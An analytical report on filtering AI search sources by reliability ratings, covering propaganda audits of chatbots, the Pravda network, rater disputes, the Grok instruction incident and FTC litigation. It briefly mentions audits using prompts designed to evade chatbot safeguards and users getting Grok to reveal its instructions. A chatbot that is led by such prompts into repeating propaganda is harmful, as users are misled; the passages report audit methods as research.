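Exclusion changed each model's total by no more than one question. One reason may be that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable, so even a strict filter would have let most of them through. Adding credibility to the ranking made all three models worse. Ge and colleagues point out that the most credible source often doesn't have the most relevant evidence. They also had to use a separate prediction model to convert each description into a number, which introduced errors.

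Describing the source to the model worked best, but the gains were between 5 and 14 questions out of 611, and chance could account for any one of them. Almost every overall score in the table was also lower than the 79.5% a program would get by always answering "no", which was correct for 486 of the questions. On a measure that weights "yes" and "no" questions equally, the descriptions still raised Llama's score from 66.1 to 68.0 and Mistral's from 70.8 to 73.1.

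The test may overstate how useful the ratings are. Media Bias/Fact Check counts failed fact checks in its ratings, so some sites may have been rated low partly because they had published the claims used in the test.

Many sources had no rating, so Ge and colleagues had a language model search for information about each of these and write a description, but this brought no clear benefit. The method comes from *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (2024), which proposed that models write short profiles of a source's ownership, bias and record, like those on Media Bias/Fact Check.

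Models are still poor at profiling outlets. Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum (2026), in *MEDIAREF*, asked eight models to profile 200 outlets and compared the results with Media Bias/Fact Check's profiles. The models reproduced only 24% to 30% of the facts in those profiles, even when they could draw on 21,921 web documents about the outlets. They contradicted 5% to 11% of the facts. GPT-5 mini made the fewest errors but recovered no more facts than much smaller models. A model's profile can't yet replace the rater's, though it may contain true and useful facts that Media Bias/Fact Check left out.

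### What a better test would need

A better test would use real articles and ratings issued before those articles appeared, so that the ratings couldn't already reflect the answers. Researchers would need to establish the correct answers without relying on the outlets' reputations. The test should include accurate articles from low-rated sites, false ones from high-rated sites, and pages from unrated sites, in the proportions that a search engine returns them. The answer to roughly half the questions should be "yes".

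Each model should answer every question without ratings, with real ratings, and with the same ratings shuffled among the sources. If shuffled ratings helped as much as real ones, the benefit would come from prompting the model to consider sources, and the developer wouldn't need to license ratings. A fourth condition, with perfect labels for each article, would show how much accuracy could improve with better ratings. The researchers should also report results separately for left-leaning and right-leaning sources, because an average gain could hide a loss on one side.

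Such a test would need to be larger than the existing ones. If the ratings switched 10% of the model's answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong, researchers would need about 2,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a net gain of two percentage points. The test should also use current models, because most of those in the tests above have 70 billion parameters or fewer, and a stronger model may already recognise the BBC and Mehr and give each appropriate weight without ratings.

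## Where the errors of AI search systems come from

A source filter can prevent a wrong answer only if an unreliable source caused it. Three audits of AI search supply examples of this and of three other causes: NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), and *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025). (The EBU, or European Broadcasting Union, is an alliance of public broadcasters.)

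| Cause | Example | What a filter at retrieval would do |
|---|---|---|
| The system used an unreliable source | Meta AI credited the French magazine Le Point with a false story that pro-Russian sites had spread using a fake video | Prevent the error, if the sites have low ratings and a better page exists |
| The system misreported a reliable source | ChatGPT said police had reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration, but the BBC article it cited said they had done so during his appeal | Nothing |
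| No reliable source covered the question | Only pro-Kremlin sites discuss whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia | Remove the false pages and leave the model with no evidence |
| The model answered from memory | Gemini named Francis as the current pope five weeks after his death, without citing a page | Nothing |

The number of errors a filter prevents is therefore a product:

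errors prevented = errors caused by unreliable sources × share of those sources that the filter catches × share of those questions the model then handles correctly

Suppose unreliable sources cause 30 of every 100 wrong answers, the filter catches 70% of those sources, and the model answers 60% of the affected questions correctly without them. The filter then prevents about 13 of the 100 errors. These figures are invented because audits rarely record why each answer was wrong, but the audits give some idea of each factor.

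### What AI search systems cite

A filter would remove many sources if AI search systems mostly cited unreliable sites. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to Google and Bing. Most of the queries came from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while the ordinary search engines listed 10.3. Of all the domains, 37% appeared only in AI answers.

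The researchers scored these domains using Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings, rescaled to run from −10 to 10. Bing's results scored highest. Gemini's scored lowest, and ChatGPT's also scored below Google's. The other four AI systems scored between Google and Bing.

A few sites largely determined this order. Bing led mainly because it linked to its own site and to cambridge.org. Wikipedia, which scores −0.9 on the rescaled ratings, accounted for 32% of all appearances by rated domains and 41% of Gemini's, so Gemini's low score is poor evidence that it relies on propaganda. A developer who excluded every site rated below zero would also exclude Wikipedia.

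The sources from all eight systems, including Google and Bing, leaned left on average, according to Media Bias/Fact Check's bias scores. Gemini had the most extreme sources, with 6.4% of its cited domains on the far left. Filtering by reliability might increase the leftward lean, since raters tend to give right-leaning sites lower reliability scores.

Averages over so many queries are weak evidence about the questions on which propaganda matters most, because about 27% of the queries were about arts and entertainment and 17% about sport. In July 2026, NPR worked with NewsGuard to test harder questions. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true.

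The six chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left a story unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, although they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at similar rates. Evidently, the chatbots could often retrieve such a site and still reject its claim. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Google's debunked most of the stories it was asked about, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

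NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. A filter might have prevented some of those failures. But an obscure question can produce both bad search results and a wrong answer, so the pattern doesn't prove that the sources caused the failures.

### Two measurements of the Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 sites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025) reports that ten chatbots audited by NewsGuard repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. The chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18%, according to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network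 floods western AI chatbots*.

Alyukov and colleagues got a much lower figure seven weeks later. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions from Britain and Switzerland, putting each question to each chatbot four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as "Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine?", and requested a yes or no followed by an explanation and sources. They say NewsGuard used obscure prompts designed to evade the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard's later audits do include hostile prompts. Ynetnews' *Claude increasingly trips over Russian, Iranian propaganda, report says* describes a 2026 audit that simulated innocent, leading and malign users. A chatbot that correctly answers "no" to an innocent question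 may still write a false article if a malign user asks for one.

Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. The breakdown in The Decoder doesn't fit that objection, because it lists debunked claims separately even when the chatbot cited a misleading source. Outsiders can't check which account is right because NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules.

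The two tests also covered different chatbots, and the companies may have corrected some answers after NewsGuard's report. Similarly, after NPR's test, Microsoft's search engine stopped producing AI summaries for the failed queries that NPR had shared with the company.

Only four answers in the study used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never cited the network. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that did cite it, and most of those didn't support the false claim. Judging by the citations, blocking every Pravda site would have removed the source of at most four of the 21 false answers, though the number could be higher if the chatbots also used Pravda pages that they didn't cite.

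Blocking the network would also have helped with some of the 30 other answers that cited Pravda. About a third of them presented its claims as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives readers a false impression even if the chatbot doesn't endorse them.

### Questions that reliable sources don't cover

Alyukov and colleagues compared three kinds of question and attributed the Pravda citations to data voids, topics for which a search finds little or no reliable material.

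| Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three about well-known claims that major media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Five about detailed claims that only pro-Kremlin sources carried | 160 | 20 (13%) |

NewsGuard's own co-chief executive, Crovitz, had offered the same explanation earlier in *‘Data Voids’ Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation*, writing that misinformation sites are often the only news sources the models can find. Lawfare describes the opposite case, the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which media around the world covered heavily. All the leading chatbots NewsGuard tested on it, except the Chinese model DeepSeek, correctly attributed the massacre to Russia.

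The comparison in the table can't fully separate the effect of missing coverage from the effect of similar wording. The researchers wrote their detailed questions to mirror particular Pravda stories, so search software might have ranked those stories highly even if a few reliable pages had existed. Errors that arise from data voids may also involve manipulation. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) warns that hostile states may target these gaps deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that Pravda does so, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject.

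A developer's filter would work the same way whatever the network's motives. If it removes the only pages about the Armenian laboratories, the model has to respond that it found no reliable evidence. Chatbots have become less likely to do that. In NewsGuard's audits, they declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. If every response was a false answer, a debunk or a refusal, the share of debunks also rose, from 51% to 65%. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the false share rose by about a third, from 26% to 35%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase in false claims to fewer refusals and to web access, which improved some answers but brought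 misinformation into others.

NewsGuard's more recent figures are somewhat lower. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that in January 2026, 11 chatbots tested on ten false claims repeated them more than 28% of the time. In May, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reported that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in 15% of its answers to typical users, citing Russian state-affiliated media every time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in only 4% of answers to similar prompts. The new audit used only ten Russian claims, so the 15% may represent as few as three answers. Still, a filter is meant to prevent errors of this kind.

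NewsGuard sells a remedy for the problem it measures. The CEPA opinion article *Russian propaganda infects AI chatbots* describes NewsGuard's live data feed for AI developers, which identifies Russian, Chinese and Iranian disinformation sites and debunks their claims. NewsGuard also invites readers of its audit pages to ask about working with the company, and it draws its test questions from its own database of false claims.

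This doesn't make the failure rates wrong. NPR reviewed the answers itself and still found that chatbots failed to debunk about a quarter of the stories, although it relied on NewsGuard for the stories and the fact-checks. But the audits test chatbots as released, and a developer deciding whether to buy the feed would need to see the same chatbot tested with and without it.

### When the sources are reputable

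The EBU and BBC unintentionally came close to testing a strict filter. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The journalists evaluated 2,709 answers.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
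|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes sourcing issues such as a true statement with a missing or irrelevant link, so it is not a rate of false answers. The accuracy figure is more relevant here. Overall, 20% of answers had significant accuracy issues, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18% and 22%.

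Any filter based on source ratings would have missed many of these errors. Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Gemini used a satirical Radio France segment as evidence on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity attributed a quotation to Birmingham City Council, but none of the sources it cited contained the quotation. Among the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with quotation accuracy.

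A rating for the whole BBC website applies equally to a current article and one that is almost 20 years old, and Radio France's rating covers both its news and its comedy. Developers could better address these errors by checking publication dates, identifying satire, and comparing each quotation with the page it supposedly came from.

The study doesn't show how many of the inaccurate answers misreported a source and how many came from the assistants' memory. Asking assistants to use a particular broadcaster may also have led them to attach its name to unrelated material. The journalists were judging how AI companies treated their own employers' work, at a time when those broadcasters wanted more control over its use. An earlier BBC study measured misreporting more directly. According to DW, it found that almost one fifth of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors.

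In the BBC's part of the research, the share of the assistants' answers with significant accuracy issues fell from 31% in December 2024 to 25% about six months later, and newer models may well do better. But that improvement can't be attributed to a filter, and as long as models misreport good sources, better sources alone won't make their answers accurate.

### Open web search and a curated collection

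In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) report results that seem more favorable to source selection. They tested 15 models on claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They scored the models by F1, on which 1 is perfect, and weighted the six verdicts equally.

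Without search, ordinary models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini models did worse with it. The models then received the most relevant summaries from a collection of 24,451 PolitiFact articles, and GPT-4o reached 0.90 without searching the web. Even the version of GPT-4o with web search gained another 0.16 from the summaries.

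The test was very easy because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. When the software supplied six summaries, they included the one about the claim in question 98% of the time, so the model mostly had to find that summary and copy its verdict. The result doesn't show how well a model would do with a general collection of highly rated news sites.

The links that the models cited in open search are better evidence about filtering. They came mostly from fact-checkers, followed by news outlets and government sites, and leaned left even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. Their NewsGuard scores clustered at the top of the scale, with a peak at 100, so a threshold of 60 would have removed few of them and could hardly have closed the gap between open search and the curated collection.

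GPT-4o with search linked to the exact PolitiFact article for 46% of the claims. It gave no link for another 36%, so it may have answered some of those from memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave links for only 14 of more than 6,000 claims. Zhang and colleagues also found that in ordinary searches, 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. A missing link doesn't prove that a model used no source, but a retrieval filter has no effect on answers given without retrieval.

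Having the right page helped most in DeVerna and colleagues' test, and whether a page is right depends on its relevance as much as its reliability. Curated collections are therefore promising for claims that professionals have already checked. They are less useful for breaking news, because nobody has yet written the pages they would include.

### New sites and copied sites

A filter also needs ratings for the sites a system is likely to find. NewsGuard rates roughly 35,000 sources, so it could cover at most 28% of the 124,287 domains in Zhang and colleagues' dataset. Many of the other domains presumably don't publish news. But Copilot and Gemini cited sites that were, on average, much less popular than those in Google's or Bing's results, and raters are less likely to have covered such sites.

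Propagandists can also create sites faster than people can rate them. In its glossary, NewsGuard describes CopyCop, a network whose sites mimic news outlets, and Doppelganger, a Kremlin-backed campaign that clones real outlets. A clone has a different web address from the original, so a filter that matches addresses will treat it as unrated. A filter that matched outlets by name might do worse by giving the clone the original's high score.

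If a network opens ten sites a week and NewsGuard's analysts and editors need three weeks to rate each one, about 30 of its sites will be unrated at any time, and the network can publish its newest claims on those.

Developers can close part of this gap by blocking known networks from a quickly updated list. Pravda publishes at addresses such as nato.news-pravda.com and usa.news-pravda.com, and a single rule for news-pravda.com blocks both. A stricter option is to answer news questions only from sites that already have good ratings, as NewsGuard's own chatbot does. This excludes all new sites, including an honest local news site that opened last month.

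Neither option stops a false claim that reaches the system through a reputable site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles and Community Notes on X often cited Pravda sites. Of the rated sites in Zhang and colleagues' study, Wikipedia was the one AI search systems relied on most. A filter that scores only Wikipedia itself would miss these citations, but a developer could check which sources a Wikipedia passage cites before using it.

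### What companies say about their use of ratings

There is little public evidence that AI search systems use ratings of ordinary news sites. NewsGuard says AI companies have bought its data only for excluding state-run media.

In their statements to NPR, none of the companies named a rater, a threshold or a list of blocked sites. OpenAI pointed to its published rules for model behaviour, under which the assistant should focus on "evidence-based information from reliable sources". Anthropic said that Claude is designed to give reliable information and to note when sources conflict or carry a particular viewpoint. Microsoft said that its AI answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Meta mentioned filtering its models' training data.

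Citations don't show whether a company filters sources by reliability ratings. Zhang and colleagues could record only the sources that users see, but a system may retrieve and discard many other pages before it answers. If an outlet never appears, the developer may have blocked it, the ranking software may have placed it too low, or the publisher may have blocked the company's crawler. High scores among the cited sites don't prove that a company uses ratings either, because a system that favours well-known outlets would produce much the same list. An outlet therefore can't find out whether a low rating has reduced its readership unless the company tells it.

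## Who decides which sources count as reliable

An outlet that NewsGuard marks down can read the reasons and complain. If an AI company then uses the score to drop the outlet from its training data or search results, the outlet and the company's users may never find out. How much this matters depends partly on whether the score records facts or opinions.

### Which parts of a rating are open to dispute

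Most of NewsGuard's criteria involve both matters of fact and contestable judgements, on which informed people can differ after seeing the same evidence. Whether a site names its owner is mostly a matter of fact, because anyone can look it up, but judging whether a falsehood is egregious is contestable.

| Criterion | Points | What a checker can look up | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
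| False content | 22 | In many cases, whether a particular claim is false | Whether the falsehoods are serious and frequent enough to fail the site |
| Responsible reporting | 18 | Whether articles name their sources | Whether the sources are good enough and the account is fair |
| News and opinion | 12.5 | Whether the site labels opinion pieces | Whether its news reports argue for a position |
| Deceptive headlines | 10 | What the headline and the article say | Whether the headline would mislead a reader |
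| Corrections | 12.5 | Whether the site has published any | Whether it corrects enough of its mistakes |
| Ownership, advertising, leadership and writers | 25 | Whether the site gives the information | Whether readers can find it easily enough |

The criteria on false content, responsible reporting, opinion and headlines depend mainly on judgement, and together they are worth 62.5 points. A site that passes all four scores above 60 even if it fails everything else, while one that fails all four can score at most 37.5. These contestable judgements alone can therefore determine whether a site meets a threshold of 60, and the more factual criteria matter only for sites with mixed results on the four.

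In the dispute over USA Today, NewsGuard and its critics agreed on the facts but made different judgements about whether a newspaper that exposes its own scandal should keep a perfect score. More evidence about the articles wouldn't settle that disagreement.

NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index agreed on a contestable judgement about the Italian sites Pratelli and Petrocchi studied, but disagreed on a factual one. Raters can agree on a contestable judgement because they share assumptions, so their agreement doesn't put it beyond dispute.

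### The accountability objection

Critics can turn this into an argument against filtering:

1. Ratings contain contestable judgements.
2. A filter applies those judgements to every user.
3. Users can't see what the filter removed.
4. A developer who filters therefore settles public disputes on behalf of users without having to answer to them.

The objection that reliability ratings rest on contestable judgements is weakest for the lowest-rated sites. Few informed people would defend a site that invents its stories, so a developer who removed only such sites would seldom be taking sides. The objection is much stronger for sites that raters disagree about, such as Common Dreams.

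Developers already make choices that apply to every user. Standard filters discard most of a web crawl, and every search engine ranks some pages above others. Not filtering by reliability is also a choice, because it leaves in place the skew that publishers create by blocking crawlers. Developers therefore have to choose somehow, and NewsGuard at least gives written reasons for each score, which a quality classifier doesn't. But neither point shows that developers should choose by one company's scores. Filtering by reliability also requires them to take a position on disputes that don't arise when they remove repeated lines.

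Developers could remove much of the secrecy by publishing the domains they exclude from training and by having chatbots disclose filtered search results. A chatbot could, for example, tell the user that it had left out six results and offer to show them. Filtering is harder to make transparent in training, because a list of excluded domains would show which sites are missing but not how they would have changed the model's answers. To find that out, the developer would have to train a second model with those sites included.

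Defenders can also argue that no developer has the final say over which sources people can use, since readers can still visit the excluded sites and users can switch to another chatbot. But switching helps only if chatbots exclude different sources. If five of the six leading chatbots used the same ratings and a threshold of 60, a newspaper whose score fell from 61 to 59 would disappear from all five, and users wouldn't know which chatbot still included it.

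The objection is therefore a strong reason for a developer not to secretly exclude sites in the middle of the scale, especially if its competitors rely on the same rater, but it doesn't rule out filtering in general.

### Leaving the decision to an outside rater

A developer might leave judgements about reliability to a specialist and claim to make none of its own. In *Truthful AI* (2021), Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that relying on trusted sources moves the problem to those sources. They propose truthfulness standards for AI systems, along with institutions to evaluate them, but warn that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship or propaganda.

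A developer that filters by ratings has to judge whether the rater is reliable, and the rater judges whole sites rather than individual articles. NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index disagree on seven Italian sites, so choosing one rater over the other would decide whether those sites are filtered out, even if nobody at the company had heard of them. If the developer hired someone to choose the rater, it would still have to judge whether that person was reliable.

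A developer can limit this by testing raters against individual articles. It would still have to choose the people who check those articles, but outsiders can examine a disputed verdict on one article far more easily than a score for a whole site.

### NewsGuard, Wikipedia and Grok

NewsGuard publishes its criteria but charges for its scores. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, notes in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the company appears to license its ratings only to advertisers and individual subscribers, for a fee and under private agreements. NewsGuard's licence limits publication of the scores, so a developer might need the company's permission to show users which sites it had excluded and what they scored. The restriction protects the income that pays for NewsGuard's analysts.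 It also prevents outsiders from auditing the filter as a whole, though any subscriber can look up a single site.

Wikipedia's volunteer editors rate sources in public. Their list of "perennial sources" covers several hundred outlets they have repeatedly argued about and links the verdicts to past discussions. The verdicts include "generally reliable", "no consensus", "generally unreliable" and "deprecated", the last meaning that editors should normally not cite the source. One outlet can have several entries. Fox News, for example, has one for politics and science and another for the rest of its news.

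This openness has not ended the disputes. In 2017, editors decided against using the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, and the paper protested. In 2024, they declared the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, generally unreliable on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The League and dozens of other Jewish organisations objected, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, replied that volunteers, not the Foundation, make such decisions. In 2025, Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, called for an end to source blacklists, which he believes shut out conservative views.

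These critics could at least read the arguments against a source and reply to them. But the editors who take part are self-selected and don't represent Wikipedia's readers, let alone a chatbot's users. Editors can also make exceptions to the list, such as citing a poor source for what that source said. Software that used the list to filter millions of pages would not make that distinction.

A source filter can serve its owner's interests. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then a senior engineer at xAI, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking for approval, and xAI removed it.

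The instruction excluded sources for making a particular claim, however accurate they were, so it was not a reliability rating. But it shows how easily a company can change what its chatbot consults. One employee added one sentence, and it applied to everyone who used Grok. Users noticed because they could get Grok to display its instructions. They would have had much more trouble finding a list of blocked domains inside the search software.

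xAI later began to publish Grok's instructions. In July 2025, these told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, which is itself a contestable judgement about a whole class of sources. Publication allowed people to criticise the rule, but xAI alone still decided whether to keep it.

### NewsGuard's dispute with the FTC

Government could in principle hold raters and developers accountable. The FTC's dispute with NewsGuard, which is about advertising rather than AI, shows why that is difficult.

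In May 2025, the FTC demanded documents from NewsGuard for an investigation into whether advertisers and advertising agencies had illegally agreed to boycott certain publishers. Companies often use lists of sites unsuitable for their ads, and the FTC suspected such lists had helped them coordinate. The demand had 31 parts and covered documents dating back to January 2018. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages, and in January 2026 it asked the FTC to cancel the demand. The FTC refused in March.

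NewsGuard argues that the FTC is punishing it for its opinions. Before he became FTC chairman, Ferguson wrote on X that NewsGuard had led "collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. In its January petition, NewsGuard (2026) denies favouring the left and points out that the conservative Washington Examiner scores higher than the liberal Daily Beast, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos. Neither these few pairs nor the cases chosen by critics are enough to show whether the ratings are politically skewed. NewsGuard also says that its legal costs exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. In its complaint, quoted in Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), it puts its share of the market for such services below 0.1%.

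Ferguson answers that the FTC did not single NewsGuard out. It had 17 such demands outstanding, some to organisations that had published nothing like NewsGuard's ratings. He describes his earlier statements as a public official's ordinary account of his priorities, and he notes that NewsGuard did not claim to have changed anything it published because of the demand. He also rejects NewsGuard's claim to a journalist's right to withhold material, partly because it licenses its ratings privately instead of publishing them. Keeping the scores behind a private licence may therefore weaken NewsGuard's legal protection as a news organisation.

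The FTC's orders against advertising agencies probably threaten NewsGuard more than the demand did. When Omnicom and Interpublic, two large agencies, wanted to merge, the FTC made them agree not to direct advertising based on publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. In September 2025, after Newsmax and others complained that the wording was too weak, the FTC defined these viewpoints to include "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" and adherence to journalistic standards. The FTC has since reached similar settlements with the rest of the six largest agencies.

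The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars the American media-buying business of WPP, a British advertising group, from deciding where ads go by using lists based on the truth of news reports or on another organisation's journalistic standards. The order lasts ten years and exempts fraudulent content. The agency may use such a list if an advertiser expressly asks for one, but it may not offer that client's list to another client. WPP accepted the order without admitting wrongdoing.

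NewsGuard sued the FTC on February 6, 2026. *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission* (Abufarha, 2026) summarises the complaint, which accuses the agency of violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes what happened next. In April, the FTC withdrew its demand, saying the settlements meant it no longer needed the documents. NewsGuard replied that the settlements had made its situation worse by cutting it off from customers. Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued. According to one of NewsGuard's lawyers, she refused because she found that the company had not shown irreparable harm.

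NewsGuard appealed, arguing in June that the FTC's investigation restricts its speech by burdening it financially, according to MLex's *NewsGuard tells US appeals court FTC seeks to restrict speech through probe* (2026). By early October, the appeals court had questioned the company about the harm it had suffered, as Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026, so the main question of whether the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard for its ratings remains open.

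In a related case, another judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked a similar FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). She found that the FTC likely would not have made the demand if it had not wanted to retaliate. The FTC appealed that decision too.

None of the orders binds AI developers. The FTC's theory is about competitors acting together, so it wouldn't cover a developer that chose a rater on its own, though it might cover several developers that agreed to use the same one. The definition in the orders could matter more. It counts any assessment of whether news is true as a viewpoint, even one that few informed people would dispute, with an exception only for fraud.

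### Federal rules on neutrality and accuracy

The US government has also made rules for AI systems themselves. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts.

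Under the order, models should also acknowledge uncertainty where "reliable information" is incomplete or contradictory, but the order doesn't specify who decides which information is reliable. A vendor can partly meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its instructions, specifications or test results, so a developer that sells to the government and filters by source would be safer publishing the filter. Supporters can argue that taxpayers shouldn't pay for models with hidden political biases. Opponents can answer that the officials who judge neutrality have political views of their own, and that the order's main example of ideology, diversity programmes, comes from one side of politics.

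The FTC has proposed applying a similar idea to AI products for everyone. In July 2026, it asked for comments on a draft policy statement under which a company that secretly steers its AI's answers towards an ideological goal may be deceiving consumers, even if it does so to obey a state law (FTC, 2026). The FTC reasons that AI companies present their systems as designed to give the best possible answers, so users expect answers that are meant to be true. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) quotes the draft's example of a company that trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices".

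A company could avoid the charge by telling users what its model is designed to do. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, a law firm's note, compares this with earlier proposals to let social media platforms set their own moderation rules if they published them and applied them consistently.

Under the draft, a developer could defend a source filter as a way to give users the accuracy they expect. But if the FTC used the definition from its advertising orders, it could treat the ratings behind the filter as ideological viewpoints. That risk would be greatest for an undisclosed filter that removed far more outlets on one side of politics than the other.

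The digital rights group EFF (2026) and its co-signatories urged the FTC to withdraw the draft. They argue that it would have the Commission decide which AI answers are accurate enough, that it exceeds the Commission's powers, and that its vagueness would let officials put improper pressure on companies. Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026), an opinion article, cites the Supreme Court's ruling in *Moody v. NetChoice* that government may not decide the right balance of private expression.

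The FTC's side also has a serious argument. People use AI systems for medical, legal and financial questions, and FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a Washington think tank, concludes that the integrity of these systems has become a consumer protection issue. A rule against hidden steering could also, in principle, treat all viewpoints alike, because it would compare what a company does with what it has told its users. In practice, the FTC would often need to decide whether an answer was distorted before it could show that the company had misled anyone.

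The FTC's two positions are hard to reconcile. In its advertising orders, the agency treats the truth of news reports as a matter of viewpoint, but in its draft on AI it assumes that officials can tell a truthful answer from an ideological distortion. The FTC could reply that the orders are meant to prevent collusion and the draft to prevent deception, so neither requires it to rule on truth in general. A developer would still have to guess which approach the agency would take to a reliability filter.

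The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC had apparently not issued a final statement by early December 2026. Until it does, the draft is mainly a warning to companies about how the agency might use its existing powers.

### What better procedures could fix

If neither the government nor a single company should decide which sources are reliable, developers can still improve how they make the decision.

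| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Several raters | One company no longer decides alone | Errors that the raters share, and the choice of a rule for combining them |
| Politically balanced panels | Someone from each side can challenge the other's assumptions | Criteria that favour one kind of outlet, and disputes the panel can't resolve |
| Published lists | Users and outlets can see which sites the developer excludes | The developer's power to ignore objections |
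| Appeals | Outlets can get mistakes corrected | Models already trained on the old rating, and users' lack of a say |
| User-chosen filters | Users can replace the developer's judgement with their own | The training data, and the influence of the default setting |

Using several raters helps less than it seems to, because the developer still has to decide what to do when they disagree. With both NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, a developer could have excluded the 11 Italian sites that either rater failed, or only the four that both failed. The first rule lets the harsher rater decide, and the second the more lenient one. For exclusion from training, requiring agreement is safer because it limits the filter to sites that few people would defend.

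Balanced panels face a similar choice. If removing a site requires votes from both sides, many bad sites will probably stay, just as most proposed Community Notes on X never win approval. If a majority can remove a site, the result depends on who holds the deciding vote. A balanced panel can also produce unequal results, as the gap in Ad Fontes's ratings shows.

A developer can easily publish its list of excluded sites if it made the list itself or its licence allows publication. Researchers could then test whether those sites publish more false articles, and competitors could see whether they all exclude the same ones. Propagandists could use the list to learn when they need a new domain, but they can already learn much of this by asking a chatbot questions and checking what it cites. Publication also exposes the developer to pressure from politicians and advertisers, which may be one reason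 companies disclose so little.

NewsGuard decides complaints itself, and it can't change the threshold a developer sets or the rater a developer chooses. A developer would need its own appeals process, with reviewers who didn't work on the original decision. A successful appeal can't change a model that is already trained, so the developer should invite objections before training begins. Appeals also favour outlets with the time and staff to pursue them, and a two-person site may never learn that it has something to appeal.

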